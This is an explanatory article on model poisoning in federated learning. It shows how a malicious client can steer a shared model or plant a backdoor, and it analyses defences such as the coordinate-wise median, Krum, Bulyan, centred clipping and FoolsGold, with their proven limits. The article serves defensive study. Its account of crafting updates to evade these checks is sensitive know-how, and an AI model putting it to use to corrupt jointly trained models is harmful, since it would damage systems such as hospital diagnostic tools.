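# Defences against model poisoning in federated learning, and whether a secret random start point defeats them

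## How can one participant damage a model that many train together?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates into a new version of the shared model (the global model) and sends it out, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had mobile phones in mind, because the words people type and the photographs they take would make good training data, but much of it is too private to collect.

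Clients never share their data, so the server cannot check what an update is based on. An attacker who controls a client can therefore send an update designed to harm the global model, which researchers call model poisoning. Some defences check for unusual updates, and others limit how much any update can change the result. Some researchers who study these attacks argue that an attacker can get past the defences by changing only a few neurons, starting from one picked at random and keeping that choice secret, so that defenders have no prior knowledge of where to look. Whether they are right depends on how the defences work, which depends on how the model is trained.

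### Who trains together

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) compares the two main settings. Cross-device federated learning joins phones and other small devices, up to ten billion of them. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round of training, and a given phone will probably take part only once while a model trains. Cross-silo federated learning joins organisations, typically between 2 and 100, and most of them take part in every round.

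Cross-device training had reached consumer products by 2019, when Avent and colleagues listed Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's QuickType keyboard and "Hey Siri" voice classifier as examples. Two announcements from 2026 describe cross-silo training. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026), an October press release, describes networks that the company Apheris runs. In one, nine pharmaceutical companies work together on AI for structural biology. Another connects several hospitals and, by Apheris's count, covers more than 50,000 patients. In May, DSFederal (2026), a US government contractor, advertised DeepMets, a brain-tumour detector from Taiwan AI Labs. According to the vendor, more than 20 hospitals took part in its federated training and Taiwan's drug regulator has approved it.

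These are sellers' descriptions. NVIDIA, whose FLARE software Apheris uses, writes that many projects stall after the pilot when the existing training code needs heavy rewriting. But if 20 hospitals did train a tumour detector together, and one could quietly train it to miss certain tumours, the other 19 would be using the same faulty model.

### What an update contains

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A network that labels images takes the brightness of each pixel as input and outputs a score for each possible label. It is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called its bias, and applies a simple function to the result, often one that turns negative values into zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. Training adjusts the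 parameters, which are the weights and biases, in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error on some examples.

Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers. In these layers, a small grid of weights slides across the whole picture and produces a map of where some pattern, such as an edge, occurs. Each map is called a channel. A channel corresponds roughly to a single neuron in an ordinary layer and has its own small group of parameters.

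One network that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters across a convolutional layer with 32 channels, another with 64, an ordinary layer of 512 neurons and an output layer for the ten digits. An update for this network is a list of numbers, one change per parameter. A channel in the first layer accounts for 26 of those numbers, and a neuron in the 512-neuron layer accounts for 3,137 (3,136 input weights and a bias), which is still under 0.2% of the list.

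### One round of federated averaging

The server picks the clients for the round and sends each of them the current global model. Each client trains it on local data, often for several passes, and returns its update. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the global model. McMahan and colleagues named the method federated averaging. In symbols:

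new model = old model + (n₁/n)·Δ₁ + (n₂/n)·Δ₂ + … + (n_K/n)·Δ_K

Here Δ_k is the update from client k, n_k is the number of training examples that this client holds, K is the number of clients in the round, and n is the number of examples they hold together. (In the original version the clients send back their whole retrained models and the server averages those, which comes to the same thing.)

Federated averaging relies on every client in a round starting from the same global model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-reading models, each model on its own 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either model alone.

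The table uses a toy model with two parameters, currently at (1.00, 2.00), and three clients. The fourth column shows a round in which all three clients are honest. In the last column, an attacker controls client C.

| Client | Examples | Weight | Update, all honest | Update, C malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | (+0.10, −0.10) | (+0.10, −0.10) |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | (+0.20, 0.00) | (+0.20, 0.00) |
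| C | 100 | 0.1 | (0.00, +0.10) | (−51.2, +50.6) |
| Weighted average | | | (+0.12, −0.05) | (−5.00, +5.00) |
| New global model | | | (1.12, 1.95) | (−4.00, 7.00) |

Client C has the least data and a tenth of the weight, yet it fully determines the average. The attacker chose (−5, +5) as the target and could have reached any other the same way. A smaller weight only means that the attacker has to send larger numbers.

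Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that this holds in general. If the server combines updates by a fixed weighted sum with no weight at zero, one malicious client can make the sum equal any list of numbers. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one whose output may be anything, through malice or malfunction. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other clients' updates, but an attacker without this knowledge can still get close to the target because honest updates are small. In the example, an attacker who knew nothing about A and B, and treated their updates as zero, would miss the target by 0.12 on one parameter and 0.06 on the other.

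The proof concerns the worst case. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found that the plain average held up fairly well when malicious clients were a very small share of a large population. They also reported that it was the only aggregation rule (the formula by which the server combines a round's updates) in practical use at the time. The attack in the table is crude. Its largest entry is 256 times the largest honest entry, so even a basic check on the size of updates would detect it. More careful attackers accept a weaker effect to make their updates look ordinary.

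### What the attacker alters, and to what end

In model poisoning, the attacker edits the update itself. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, for instance by giving images the wrong labels, and the client then computes its update from them by the normal procedure. Every data-poisoning attack therefore ends in some altered update, and Avent and colleagues conclude that a defence against arbitrary updates also covers data poisoning. They conjecture that some harmful updates could not come from any set of training examples, but they knew of no formal proof. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a part of a model that picks the larger of two numbers. The training signal through that part is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, but an attacker who edits the update can set it to 50.

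To edit updates on a phone, an attacker has to break into the device and take over its training software. Feeding the phone bad examples takes much less access, so a data-poisoning attacker can plausibly reach more clients but do less damage through each.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack tries to raise the model's error rate on all kinds of input. An extreme attack makes the model useless, and everyone notices. A mild one may be the better choice for some attackers, such as a competitor. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a handwriting model that would reach 85% accuracy without an attack but reaches only 78% to 82% with one. The operator has never seen the 85% model and will probably assume that the lower accuracy is the best available.

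A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The model performs normally on everything else, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Sometimes the chosen inputs carry an added mark, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. In other cases they share a natural feature. Avent and colleagues mention a model that labels every green car a bird, even when the photograph has not been altered. An attack that spoils the model for everyone except one small group is hard to classify as either a backdoor or an attack on overall accuracy.

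Here, "model poisoning" covers any deliberately altered update, whatever its aim. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) uses the term only for untargeted attacks and treats backdoors as a separate threat. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes poisoning as the main focus of research on attacks, especially in 2023 and 2024.

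### What the server sees and what the attacker controls

The server holds the global model and receives the clients' updates. It may also have its own small test set. It doesn't have the clients' data and can't watch them train, so it can't recompute an update to check whether it is genuine.

Some systems hide even the individual updates from the server, because an update can reveal a lot about the data used to compute it. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple language model with one parameter for each word, where the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words the user typed. Help Net Security's *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (2026) explains the same concern for medical records, using heart recordings from several hospitals. One remedy is secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to let the server learn the sum of the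 updates but no individual update. This also prevents a defender from inspecting individual updates, as most detection methods require.

Researchers usually assume that the attacker controls only some of the clients, and that the server and the other clients are honest. The attacker can read the data on its own clients, coordinate what they send, and see the global model's parameters, which the server sends out for training. Most work also assumes that the attacker knows the aggregation rule. Blanchard and colleagues further assume that it sees the honest clients' updates, which suits a worst-case proof. Shejwalkar and colleagues leave out knowledge of everyone's data because they think it unrealistic in practice.

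How useful these powers are depends on the setting. A single malicious phone among hundreds of millions may get to send one update or none, and its copy of the global model goes out of date as soon as the round ends. An attacker would need a great many phones to take part in most rounds, which is expensive. But a malicious hospital in a group of 20 takes part every time, so it can watch how the global model responds and adjust its next update.

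Avent and colleagues conclude that control of one client may do no damage in the cross-device setting but a great deal in the cross-silo one. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in cross-silo training because the participants have signed contracts and run professionally maintained software. These positions are compatible, since the first concerns the size of the damage and the second its likelihood. But a contract that binds a participant, such as a hospital, doesn't stop an intruder who has broken into its network, so against intruders the argument of Shejwalkar and colleagues depends entirely on how well the software is maintained.

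### Why honest updates differ from one another

If all clients drew their data from the same source, honest updates would resemble each other closely and an altered one would have little cover. Real clients have heterogeneous data, which the technical literature calls non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Avent and colleagues sort the differences into several kinds:

- The inputs differ. Two people write the same word with different slants and stroke widths.
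- The labels occur in different proportions. Photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia.
- The same label goes with different-looking inputs. Parked cars have snow on them in some regions and never in others.
- The same input gets different labels, as when people disagree about whether a sentence sounds friendly.
- Some clients simply have far more data than others.

Each of these makes the updates differ, because an update records what would lower the error on one client's data. In the table above, A's update lowers the second parameter, C's raises it, and B's leaves it unchanged, even though all three clients are honest. Longer training between rounds makes the updates differ more, because each client moves further towards the model that best fits its own data.

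An honest client's update can also be concentrated in a small part of the model, much like an attack confined to a few neurons. Many language models store a separate group of parameters for each word in their vocabulary, and Avent and colleagues note that a client's data often affect only the groups for words the client has used. A large change in one small part of the model, with almost none in the neighbouring parts, may therefore come from an attacker or from someone with an unusual vocabulary.

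Wang and colleagues give this spread as the first reason that poisoned updates are hard to detect. A server that discards updates far from the rest will also discard those from the hospital with unusual patients, and lose the data that made the hospital worth including. If the server instead accepts the full range of honest updates, a malicious client can move the model in every round by about as much as an unusual honest client would.

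## Can the server combine updates so that a minority cannot move the result far?

A single client can move a plain average anywhere, so the server can instead combine updates with a rule that limits how far a minority can shift the result, whatever their updates contain. Researchers call this robust aggregation. These rules differ in how much computation they need, how many malicious clients they withstand, and how far those clients can still shift the result.

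In the formulas below, n clients send updates x₁, …, x_n, each a list of d numbers, and an attacker controls f of the clients. The server may have the value of f or an estimate of it, but it has no list of which clients are malicious. Every rule needs an honest majority, so f must be less than n/2.

### The median and the trimmed mean

The simplest rules handle each parameter separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values that the clients sent for a parameter and takes the middle one, or the midpoint of the two middle ones if n is even:

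result[k] = median of x₁[k], x₂[k], …, x_n[k], for each parameter k

In the earlier toy round, honest clients A and B sent (+0.10, −0.10) and (+0.20, 0.00), and malicious client C sent (−51.2, +50.6). The coordinate-wise median is (+0.10, 0.00), close to the average of A and B, (+0.15, −0.05). The median would be the same if C had sent (−1, +1).

The trimmed mean removes a fixed share β of the values at each end and averages what is left:

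result[k] = average of the values x_i[k] that remain after removing the βn largest and the βn smallest

For the trimmed mean, the server has to choose β, which must be at least f/n. If the server removes five values at each end and ten malicious clients all send enormous numbers, five of those numbers stay in the average and trimming no longer protects the result. With β set high enough, the trimmed mean withstands any f below n/2, as the median does. Both methods need little computation. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists the computing time as proportional to dn for the median and dn·log n for the trimmed mean. A plain average also takes time proportional to dn.

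Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy these two rules give up. They assumed that every client draws s examples from the same source and that the error surface is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point (a strongly convex problem). With α for the malicious share f/n, and ignoring constants and logarithms, no method can bring the error in the learned parameters below

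α/√s + 1/√(s·n)

The second term remains even without an attacker, because the clients together hold only s·n examples. The first is the error that malicious clients add. It doesn't shrink when more clients join unless α falls too, and it exceeds the second term when α is greater than 1/√n, which for 50 clients means at least eight malicious ones. The trimmed mean reaches this limit. The median adds another term, 1/s, which is harmless if each client holds at least about as many examples as there are clients. However, a neural network's error surface isn't bowl-shaped and real clients' data differ, so a real system will probably do worse.

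### Ten malicious clients among fifty

Suppose that 40 honest clients send values for one parameter that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and ten malicious clients send values far above all of these. The median of the 50 values lies between the 25th and 26th lowest. Both are honest values, because the malicious values fill the top ten places, but they sit about 62.5% of the way up the honest group instead of halfway. In a normal distribution, 62.5% of values lie below about 0.32σ, so the malicious clients have moved the median by about 0.32σ. No other choice of ten values would move it further.

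The average has no such limit. If the ten malicious clients send 1,000σ, the average moves by 200σ. A trimmed mean that drops the ten highest and ten lowest values removes all ten malicious values, but it also removes the ten lowest honest ones, so the remaining 30 average about 0.4σ. In this example the trimmed mean does slightly worse than the median, although its general guarantee is better.

A shift of 0.32σ is small in a single round, about twice the chance error of 0.16σ (σ/√40) in the average of 40 honest values. But an attacker can push in the same direction every round, while chance errors vary in direction and partly cancel. Over 100 rounds, independent errors of 0.16σ add up to about 1.6σ, whereas pushes of 0.32σ would add up to 32σ if the honest updates stayed the same. In practice, honest updates pull the model back more strongly as it moves away from its best parameters, and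 the drift stops where pull and push balance. If the model's error depends only weakly on a parameter, that parameter can drift a long way before this happens.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved a general version of this. Their result applies to any method whose output would stay the same if the clients' names were shuffled in every round, which includes every rule that uses only the current round's updates. Given enough clients, there are bowl-shaped problems on which such a method keeps an error of at least the order of δσ²/μ, where δ is the malicious share of clients, σ² is the variance of honest updates and μ measures how steeply the bowl curves. The result covers the median and the trimmed mean, as well as Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median, which are described below.

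An attacker can also push every parameter at once. If each of d parameters moves by 0.32σ, the whole result moves by 0.32σ√d, and √d is about 1,290 for the digit-reading network with 1,663,370 parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares rules that treat parameters separately with the best possible rules. If the server can assume only that the honest updates' variance in any one direction is at most σ², the worst-case error is of order σ√(αd) for the former and σ√α for the latter. The better rules have been hard to use. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the computing time of earlier estimators of this kind grows with d², which is nearly three trillion for the digit-reading network.

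### Comparing whole updates: Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Blanchard and colleagues took a different approach with Krum, which returns one of the updates it received, chosen because it has close neighbours. The squared distance between two updates, ‖x_i − x_j‖², is the sum of the squared differences over all parameters. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 closest neighbours:

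score(i) = sum of ‖x_i − x_j‖² over the n − f − 2 updates x_j closest to x_i

Krum returns the update with the lowest score. Suppose five clients send the numbers 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 9, and the server allows for one malicious client. Each number's score is then the sum of its squared distances to its two closest neighbours. The scores are 0.05, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and about 150. The numbers 0.2 and 0.3 tie for the lowest score, and Krum returns 0.2 because its client is listed earlier.

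The rule works because it counts only the close neighbours. If the server added up the distances to all other updates, two malicious clients could defeat it together. One would send an extreme update to drag the centre of the whole group away from the honest updates, and the other would send an update at that false centre, which the server would select. Krum may still select a malicious update, but only one that scored no worse than the honest ones, which limits how far it can be from them. This argument works only if at least one of the neighbours is honest. Up to f of the n − f − 2 neighbours may be malicious, so n must be at least 2f + 3, the condition that *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) also gives. With 20 hospitals, Krum can allow for up to eight malicious ones.

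Krum computes the distance between every pair of updates, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of clients, as n²(d + log n) for n clients and d parameters per update. A round with 50 clients requires 1,225 distances, and a round with 5,000 requires about 12.5 million.

The proof that Krum's result points in roughly the right direction on average also requires honest clients' updates to be very close to the one they would send if they had unlimited data. With n = 50 and f = 10, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires a typical honest update to differ from that ideal update by less than about 5% of the ideal update's length. Clients can get closer by computing each update from more examples, but this helps only if they all draw their examples from the same source.

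Krum also wastes data, because it uses one update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum computes the same scores and averages the q updates with the lowest ones. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a slight variant and bounds the distance between its result and the honest average by the largest distance between two honest updates, multiplied by

(1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f))) · min(1, (n − q)/(n − f))

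With ten malicious clients among 50, this factor is 2.15 when q is 1, as in Krum, and 0.54 when q is 40. Averaging more of the low-scoring updates therefore gives a better guarantee and uses more of the data.

Measuring distance over whole updates can also hide a large change to a single parameter. Suppose honest updates to the digit-reader typically differ by 0.001 in each parameter. Two of them are then about 1.29 apart (0.001 times 1,290, the square root of the number of parameters). An update that matched one of them in every parameter except one, and differed by 1.29 in that one, would be no further away. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that earlier rules leave an attacker more room as the number of parameters grows.

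Their remedy, Bulyan, selects whole updates first and then checks each parameter separately:

1. The server runs Krum, sets the winner aside, and runs it again on the remaining updates until it has selected all but about 2f of them.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values, drops the 2f values furthest from that median, and averages the others.

An update with one extreme parameter might pass the first step, but the second removes the extreme value. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this shrinks the attacker's leeway to the order of 1/√d. The two steps discard about 4f values for each parameter, so Bulyan needs n to be at least 4f + 3. With 20 hospitals it can allow for four malicious ones, half as many as Krum. Its computing time also grows with the square of n. A later version, multi-Bulyan, is meant to waste less. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault prove in *Fast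 and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (2019) that it learns at (n − f)/n of the speed of plain averaging, which is 80% with ten malicious clients among 50.

### The geometric median

The ordinary median of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The geometric median applies the same definition to whole updates. It is the list z that makes this sum as small as possible:

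w₁‖z − x₁‖ + w₂‖z − x₂‖ + … + w_n‖z − x_n‖

Here w_i is the weight of client i, for instance its share of the training examples. The rule limits the pull of far-away updates because the distances are not squared. If they were, the best z would be the average, and an update would pull z harder the further away it was. With plain distances, the strength of each update's pull depends only on its weight. In the toy round, with equal weights, the geometric median is about (+0.12, −0.02), and it would hardly change if C's numbers were a thousand times larger.

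Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use a rule of this kind because it can work under secure aggregation, where the server sees only sums. It starts from a guess at z. Each client scales down its contribution according to its distance from the guess, the server receives the sum and computes a better guess, and after a few repetitions the guess settles. This takes about three times the communication of plain averaging. The server doesn't need to know f, and the rule works as long as malicious clients hold less than half of the total weight. (If the weights are example counts that clients report themselves, an attacker could try to buy weight by exaggerating.)

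The guarantee becomes weak well before malicious clients hold half the weight. If they hold a share θ, the result can be up to 2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) times as far from the best model as the furthest honest client is. That is 2.7 times as far with a share of 20%, and 11 times as far with 45%. Pillutla and colleagues also assume that a malicious client sends a false update but otherwise follows the protocol. The guarantee does not cover a client that lies about its distance in each repetition, and they state that no method built only from secure averages can withstand such clients. An attacker who has taken over a client's software, as model poisoning normally requires, might well be able to lie in this way.

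### Centred clipping and the use of memory

Karimireddy and colleagues designed centred clipping to get around some of these costs. The server starts from a reference point v, normally the combined update of the previous round. It measures how far each update is from v, shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius τ to exactly τ, and adds the average of the differences to v:

new v = v + (1/n) · sum of (x_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)

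The server can repeat the step, but once is often enough. With n clients, each can move v by at most τ/n per step, so ten out of 50 can together move it by at most 0.2τ. Computing time grows in proportion to n, and the one-step version works with secure aggregation.

In the toy round, with v at zero and τ at 0.2, the rule leaves A's and B's updates unchanged and shortens C's from a length of 72 to 0.2. The result is about (+0.05, +0.01), still well short of the honest average. One malicious client in three is more than the rule's proof covers, which is a malicious share δ of at most a tenth. Even within that limit, the proven bound on the squared error is 4,000·δ·ρ², where ρ is the typical distance between honest updates, plus a term that depends on how good the starting point was. With δ at a tenth, the first part alone allows an error of 20ρ. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to tighten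 the constant. Their bound shows how the error grows with δ and ρ but gives no useful figure for a particular system.

Starting from the previous round's result does not by itself stop a push that goes the same way every round. For that, Karimireddy and colleagues add momentum on the clients' side. Each client sends a running average of its own results instead of only the latest one:

m_i = (1 − β)·(latest result of client i) + β·(previous m_i)

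(This β is a separate setting from the one in the trimmed mean.) With β at 0.9, a client in effect averages its updates over the last ten rounds. The random part of an honest client's updates partly cancels, so its variance falls to about a tenth. A steady malicious push doesn't cancel, so it is easier to distinguish from the remaining noise. In the example of 50 clients, a standard deviation about three times smaller would reduce the largest shift of the median from 0.32σ to roughly 0.1σ. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, independently proved that momentum computed by the clients strengthens robust rules.

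The remedy works only if the same clients take part repeatedly. Hospitals do, but a phone that takes part once has no earlier results to average. The proof also assumes that the same clients are malicious in every round. If the malicious group could change from round to round, the lower bound on the error would also apply to methods that use results from earlier rounds.

### What robustness means, and what no rule can do

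Each of these rules came with its own definition of success, which makes them hard to compare. Allouah and colleagues offer a single one. Choose any n − f of the updates and suppose that these are the honest ones. Call their average h, and call the average of their squared distances from h their variance. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible set of updates and every such choice,

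‖F(x₁, …, x_n) − h‖² ≤ κ · variance

The result may differ from the honest average by at most a multiple, set by the number κ (kappa), of the spread of the honest updates. This condition must hold whichever clients are honest, because the server doesn't know which ones are. The plain average fails the condition for every κ.

The table gives the values that Allouah and colleagues proved, where r = f/(n − 2f). Their version of Krum uses one more neighbour than the original when it computes the scores. Bulyan and centred clipping have different kinds of guarantees, given above.

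| Rule | Clients needed | Computing time grows with | κ | κ for 10 malicious among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | n > 2f | dn | 4(1 + r)² | 7.1 |
| Trimmed mean | n > 2f | dn·log n | 6r(1 + r) | 2.7 |
| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | dn² | 6(1 + r) | 8.0 |
| Geometric median | n > 2f | dn, plus a term for precision | 4(1 + r)² | 7.1 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | dn² | – | – |
| Centred clipping | n ≥ 10f | dn per step | – | – |
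| Limit for any rule | n > 2f | – | r | 0.33 |

A κ of 7.1 allows the median to miss by up to 2.7 times the honest spread (the square root of 7.1). The miss was only 0.32 times the spread in the example with normally distributed values because those are a favourable case, while the table covers the worst possible arrangement of updates. The trimmed mean's κ goes to zero as the malicious share does, but for the median, the geometric median and Krum, κ stays above a fixed value even with a single malicious client among thousands.

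The limit in the last row has a short proof. Suppose the server receives 50 numbers, of which 40 are 0 and ten are 1. If the ten clients that sent 1 are malicious, the honest clients all sent 0 and their variance is zero, so a robust rule has to return exactly 0. But those ten could instead be honest hospitals with unusual patients, while ten of the clients that sent 0 are malicious. Then the honest average is 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875. The server receives the same 50 numbers in both cases, so any robust rule returns 0 again and misses by 0.25. The square of that error, 0.0625, is a third of the variance, which matches the limit of f/(n − 2f) times the variance for n = 50 clients and f = 10 malicious ones.

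With heterogeneous data this limit carries over to the trained model. The gradient is the list of slopes of the error, one for each parameter, and training aims for a point where it is zero. Let G² be a bound on the average squared distance between one honest client's gradient and the average gradient of all honest clients. It measures how much the clients' data differ. If each client sends the gradient computed on all its data, then after T rounds with a (f, κ)-robust rule the best model found satisfies

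(length of the honest clients' average gradient)² ≤ 4κG² + c/T

where c depends on the problem and the starting point. More training shrinks c/T, but it leaves 4κG² as it is. Allouah and colleagues also state a lower bound, based on earlier work: no method can guarantee a value below the order of (f/n)·G² for all problems of this kind. If the clients' data are all alike, G is zero and the error can disappear in the end. Otherwise some error stays, however long the training runs and whichever rule the server uses.

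Several of these rules can also fail on heterogeneous data when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which an odd number of clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median, Krum and Bulyan always return +1 or −1. They also trained models on handwritten digits, with two of the ten digits making up about three quarters of the data. Each client computed its update from one image at a time. The models trained with the median, the geometric median and Krum learned only those two digits.

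### Mixing updates before combining them

The bound on the error is κ times the variance of the honest updates, so the server can lower it by making the updates more alike before applying the rule. Bucketing, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in a later paper, does this by averaging. The server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and gives the averages to a robust rule. Averaging in groups of two halves the variance of the honest updates.

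But one malicious update spoils its whole group. With ten malicious clients among 50 and groups of two, about nine of the 25 groups contain at least one malicious client, and at worst ten do, so the malicious share rises from 20% of updates to as much as 40% of groups. Groups of three could leave ten of 17 groups spoiled, a majority, and then no rule helps. Allouah and colleagues object to bucketing because the random grouping reduces the variance on average but weakens the guarantee in the worst case.

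Their own method, nearest-neighbour mixing, leaves nothing to chance. The server replaces every update by the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, itself included, and then applies a robust rule to the mixed updates. With 50 clients and f = 10, each mixed update is an average of 40, and at least 30 of those come from honest clients. This holds for the malicious updates too, so the mixing drags them towards the honest ones. If the rule had the coefficient κ before, the combination has at most

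8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

Apart from constants, this matches the best possible order, f/n, so it removes the weakness that the median, the geometric median and Krum have when few clients are malicious. With two malicious clients among 50, mixing lowers the median's coefficient from 4.4 to 1.8. But with ten, the formula gives 16.2, worse than the 7.1 without mixing. At that share, the case for mixing rests on experiments rather than on the proof.

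Allouah and colleagues trained a digit-reading network with 17 clients, four of them malicious, on very unevenly divided data. With plain averaging and no malicious clients, the network reached 98% accuracy. They ran five attacks against each rule and recorded the best accuracy reached during training. Under the most damaging attack, the median reached 19% alone, 43% with bucketing and 75% with nearest-neighbour mixing. The trimmed mean reached 27%, 43% and 79% respectively, although the theory had predicted no such gain because its coefficient already had the best possible order. These worst-case formulas are evidently a poor guide to which rule works better in practice. Mixing takes about as much computing time as Krum, and even the best combination fell 19 percentage points short of the 98% reached without malicious clients.

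### Choosing a rule without knowing the attacker

The trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and nearest-neighbour mixing all need a value for f, which the server can't measure directly. Setting it too low can remove the protection altogether, while setting it too high discards honest clients' data. For example, a trimmed mean that allows for 20 malicious clients among 50 keeps only ten values for each parameter. Bulyan can't run at all with 50 clients if f is above 11. The median and the geometric median don't need f, and centred clipping needs a value for τ instead.

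Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied a server that knows neither the number of malicious clients nor their methods, and that may face several groups of attackers with different aims in the same round. None of the defences they examined worked in every case, so they let the server choose among several rules as training proceeds. They report that this improved average performance and made the worst cases less severe. They also designed a new attack that increased the damage by a further 5–15%, so a server that chooses among rules with known weaknesses is still vulnerable to an attacker who studies them.

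*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) treats the problem as one of approximate agreement, in which machines that cannot all trust one another must settle on nearly the same values. *Giskard* (2026) concerns aggregation that is both robust and private in large decentralised networks. Most of the rules above are hard to combine with secure aggregation, because they sort or compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

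## Can the server pick out the poisoned updates?

Robust aggregation limits the influence of malicious updates without identifying them, whereas anomaly detection tries to identify them. The server scores each update for signs that it is malicious, then removes the most suspicious ones or gives them less weight before averaging. If the scores are accurate, this removes the attack entirely and keeps all the honest clients' data, but if they are wrong, the server discards honest data and keeps the attack.

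The server can't look at the data behind an update, so it has to compare the update with other clients' updates, an update it computes from its own data, or the same client's updates from earlier rounds. Each comparison detects only attacks that differ from honest training in what is being compared, and it also makes certain honest clients look suspicious.

### Clients that are too much alike

An attacker who controls many clients will usually have them all push the model towards the same goal. Security researchers call such clients sybils, especially when the attacker has registered them under false identities. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) presents FoolsGold, a detector that relies on this shared goal and reduces the weight of clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction.

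FoolsGold measures this with cosine similarity, as do many later detectors. For two lists of numbers a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d·b_d) / (‖a‖·‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their magnitudes, so an attacker can't change the score by multiplying an update by a thousand.

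In each round the server works out the weights as follows:

1. It adds up everything that each client has sent so far. Two sybils' updates may differ by chance in a single round, but their sums come to point towards the common goal.
2. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of sums and notes each client's highest value.
3. It corrects for honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. If client i's highest value is below client j's, the server multiplies the similarity of i to j by the ratio of the two values.
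4. It gives each client a weight of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. It then stretches the scale. With the setting that Fung and colleagues used, a weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and a weight above about 0.62 becomes 1.

Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client's highest similarity to any other client is 0.3, with one of the sybils. The correction reduces 0.3 to about 0.09, so the honest client's weight is 0.91, while each sybil's is 0.05. The last step changes these weights to 1 and 0.

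Fung and colleagues first tested the attack without a defence. Ten honest clients each held the images of one handwritten digit, and the malicious clients held 1s labelled as 7s. With plain averaging, one malicious client made the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2%. They then tested FoolsGold with 15 clients, five of which were malicious and tried to make the model mistake one label for another. The attack succeeded on less than 1% of the targeted images, for both digits and photographs of faces, however much the clients' data overlapped. FoolsGold also prevented an attack by 990 malicious clients against ten honest ones. None of the robust aggregation rules could do this, because they all need an honest majority.

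It did worst against a single malicious client, because no other attacker was sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum, set to allow for one malicious client. In their test, the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five sybils at the same time, which neither method could do by itself.

FoolsGold may wrongly penalise honest clients with very similar data. Two hospitals in one city, with the same scanners and similar patients, could easily have a similarity above 0.62, and FoolsGold might then give both a weight of zero. The correction in step 3 doesn't help them, because their highest values are equal. In the original tests on network intrusion records, FoolsGold penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the only attacker.

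FoolsGold has also done poorly against newer attacks. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with heterogeneous data and four malicious clients among 20. A backdoor triggered by a mark in the picture worked on 83% of marked images, compared with 86% under plain averaging. In a simulation of phone-like conditions, with 20 of 100 clients taking part in each round, it worked on 99.99%. This may be partly because a client that takes part only occasionally has a shorter history to compare.

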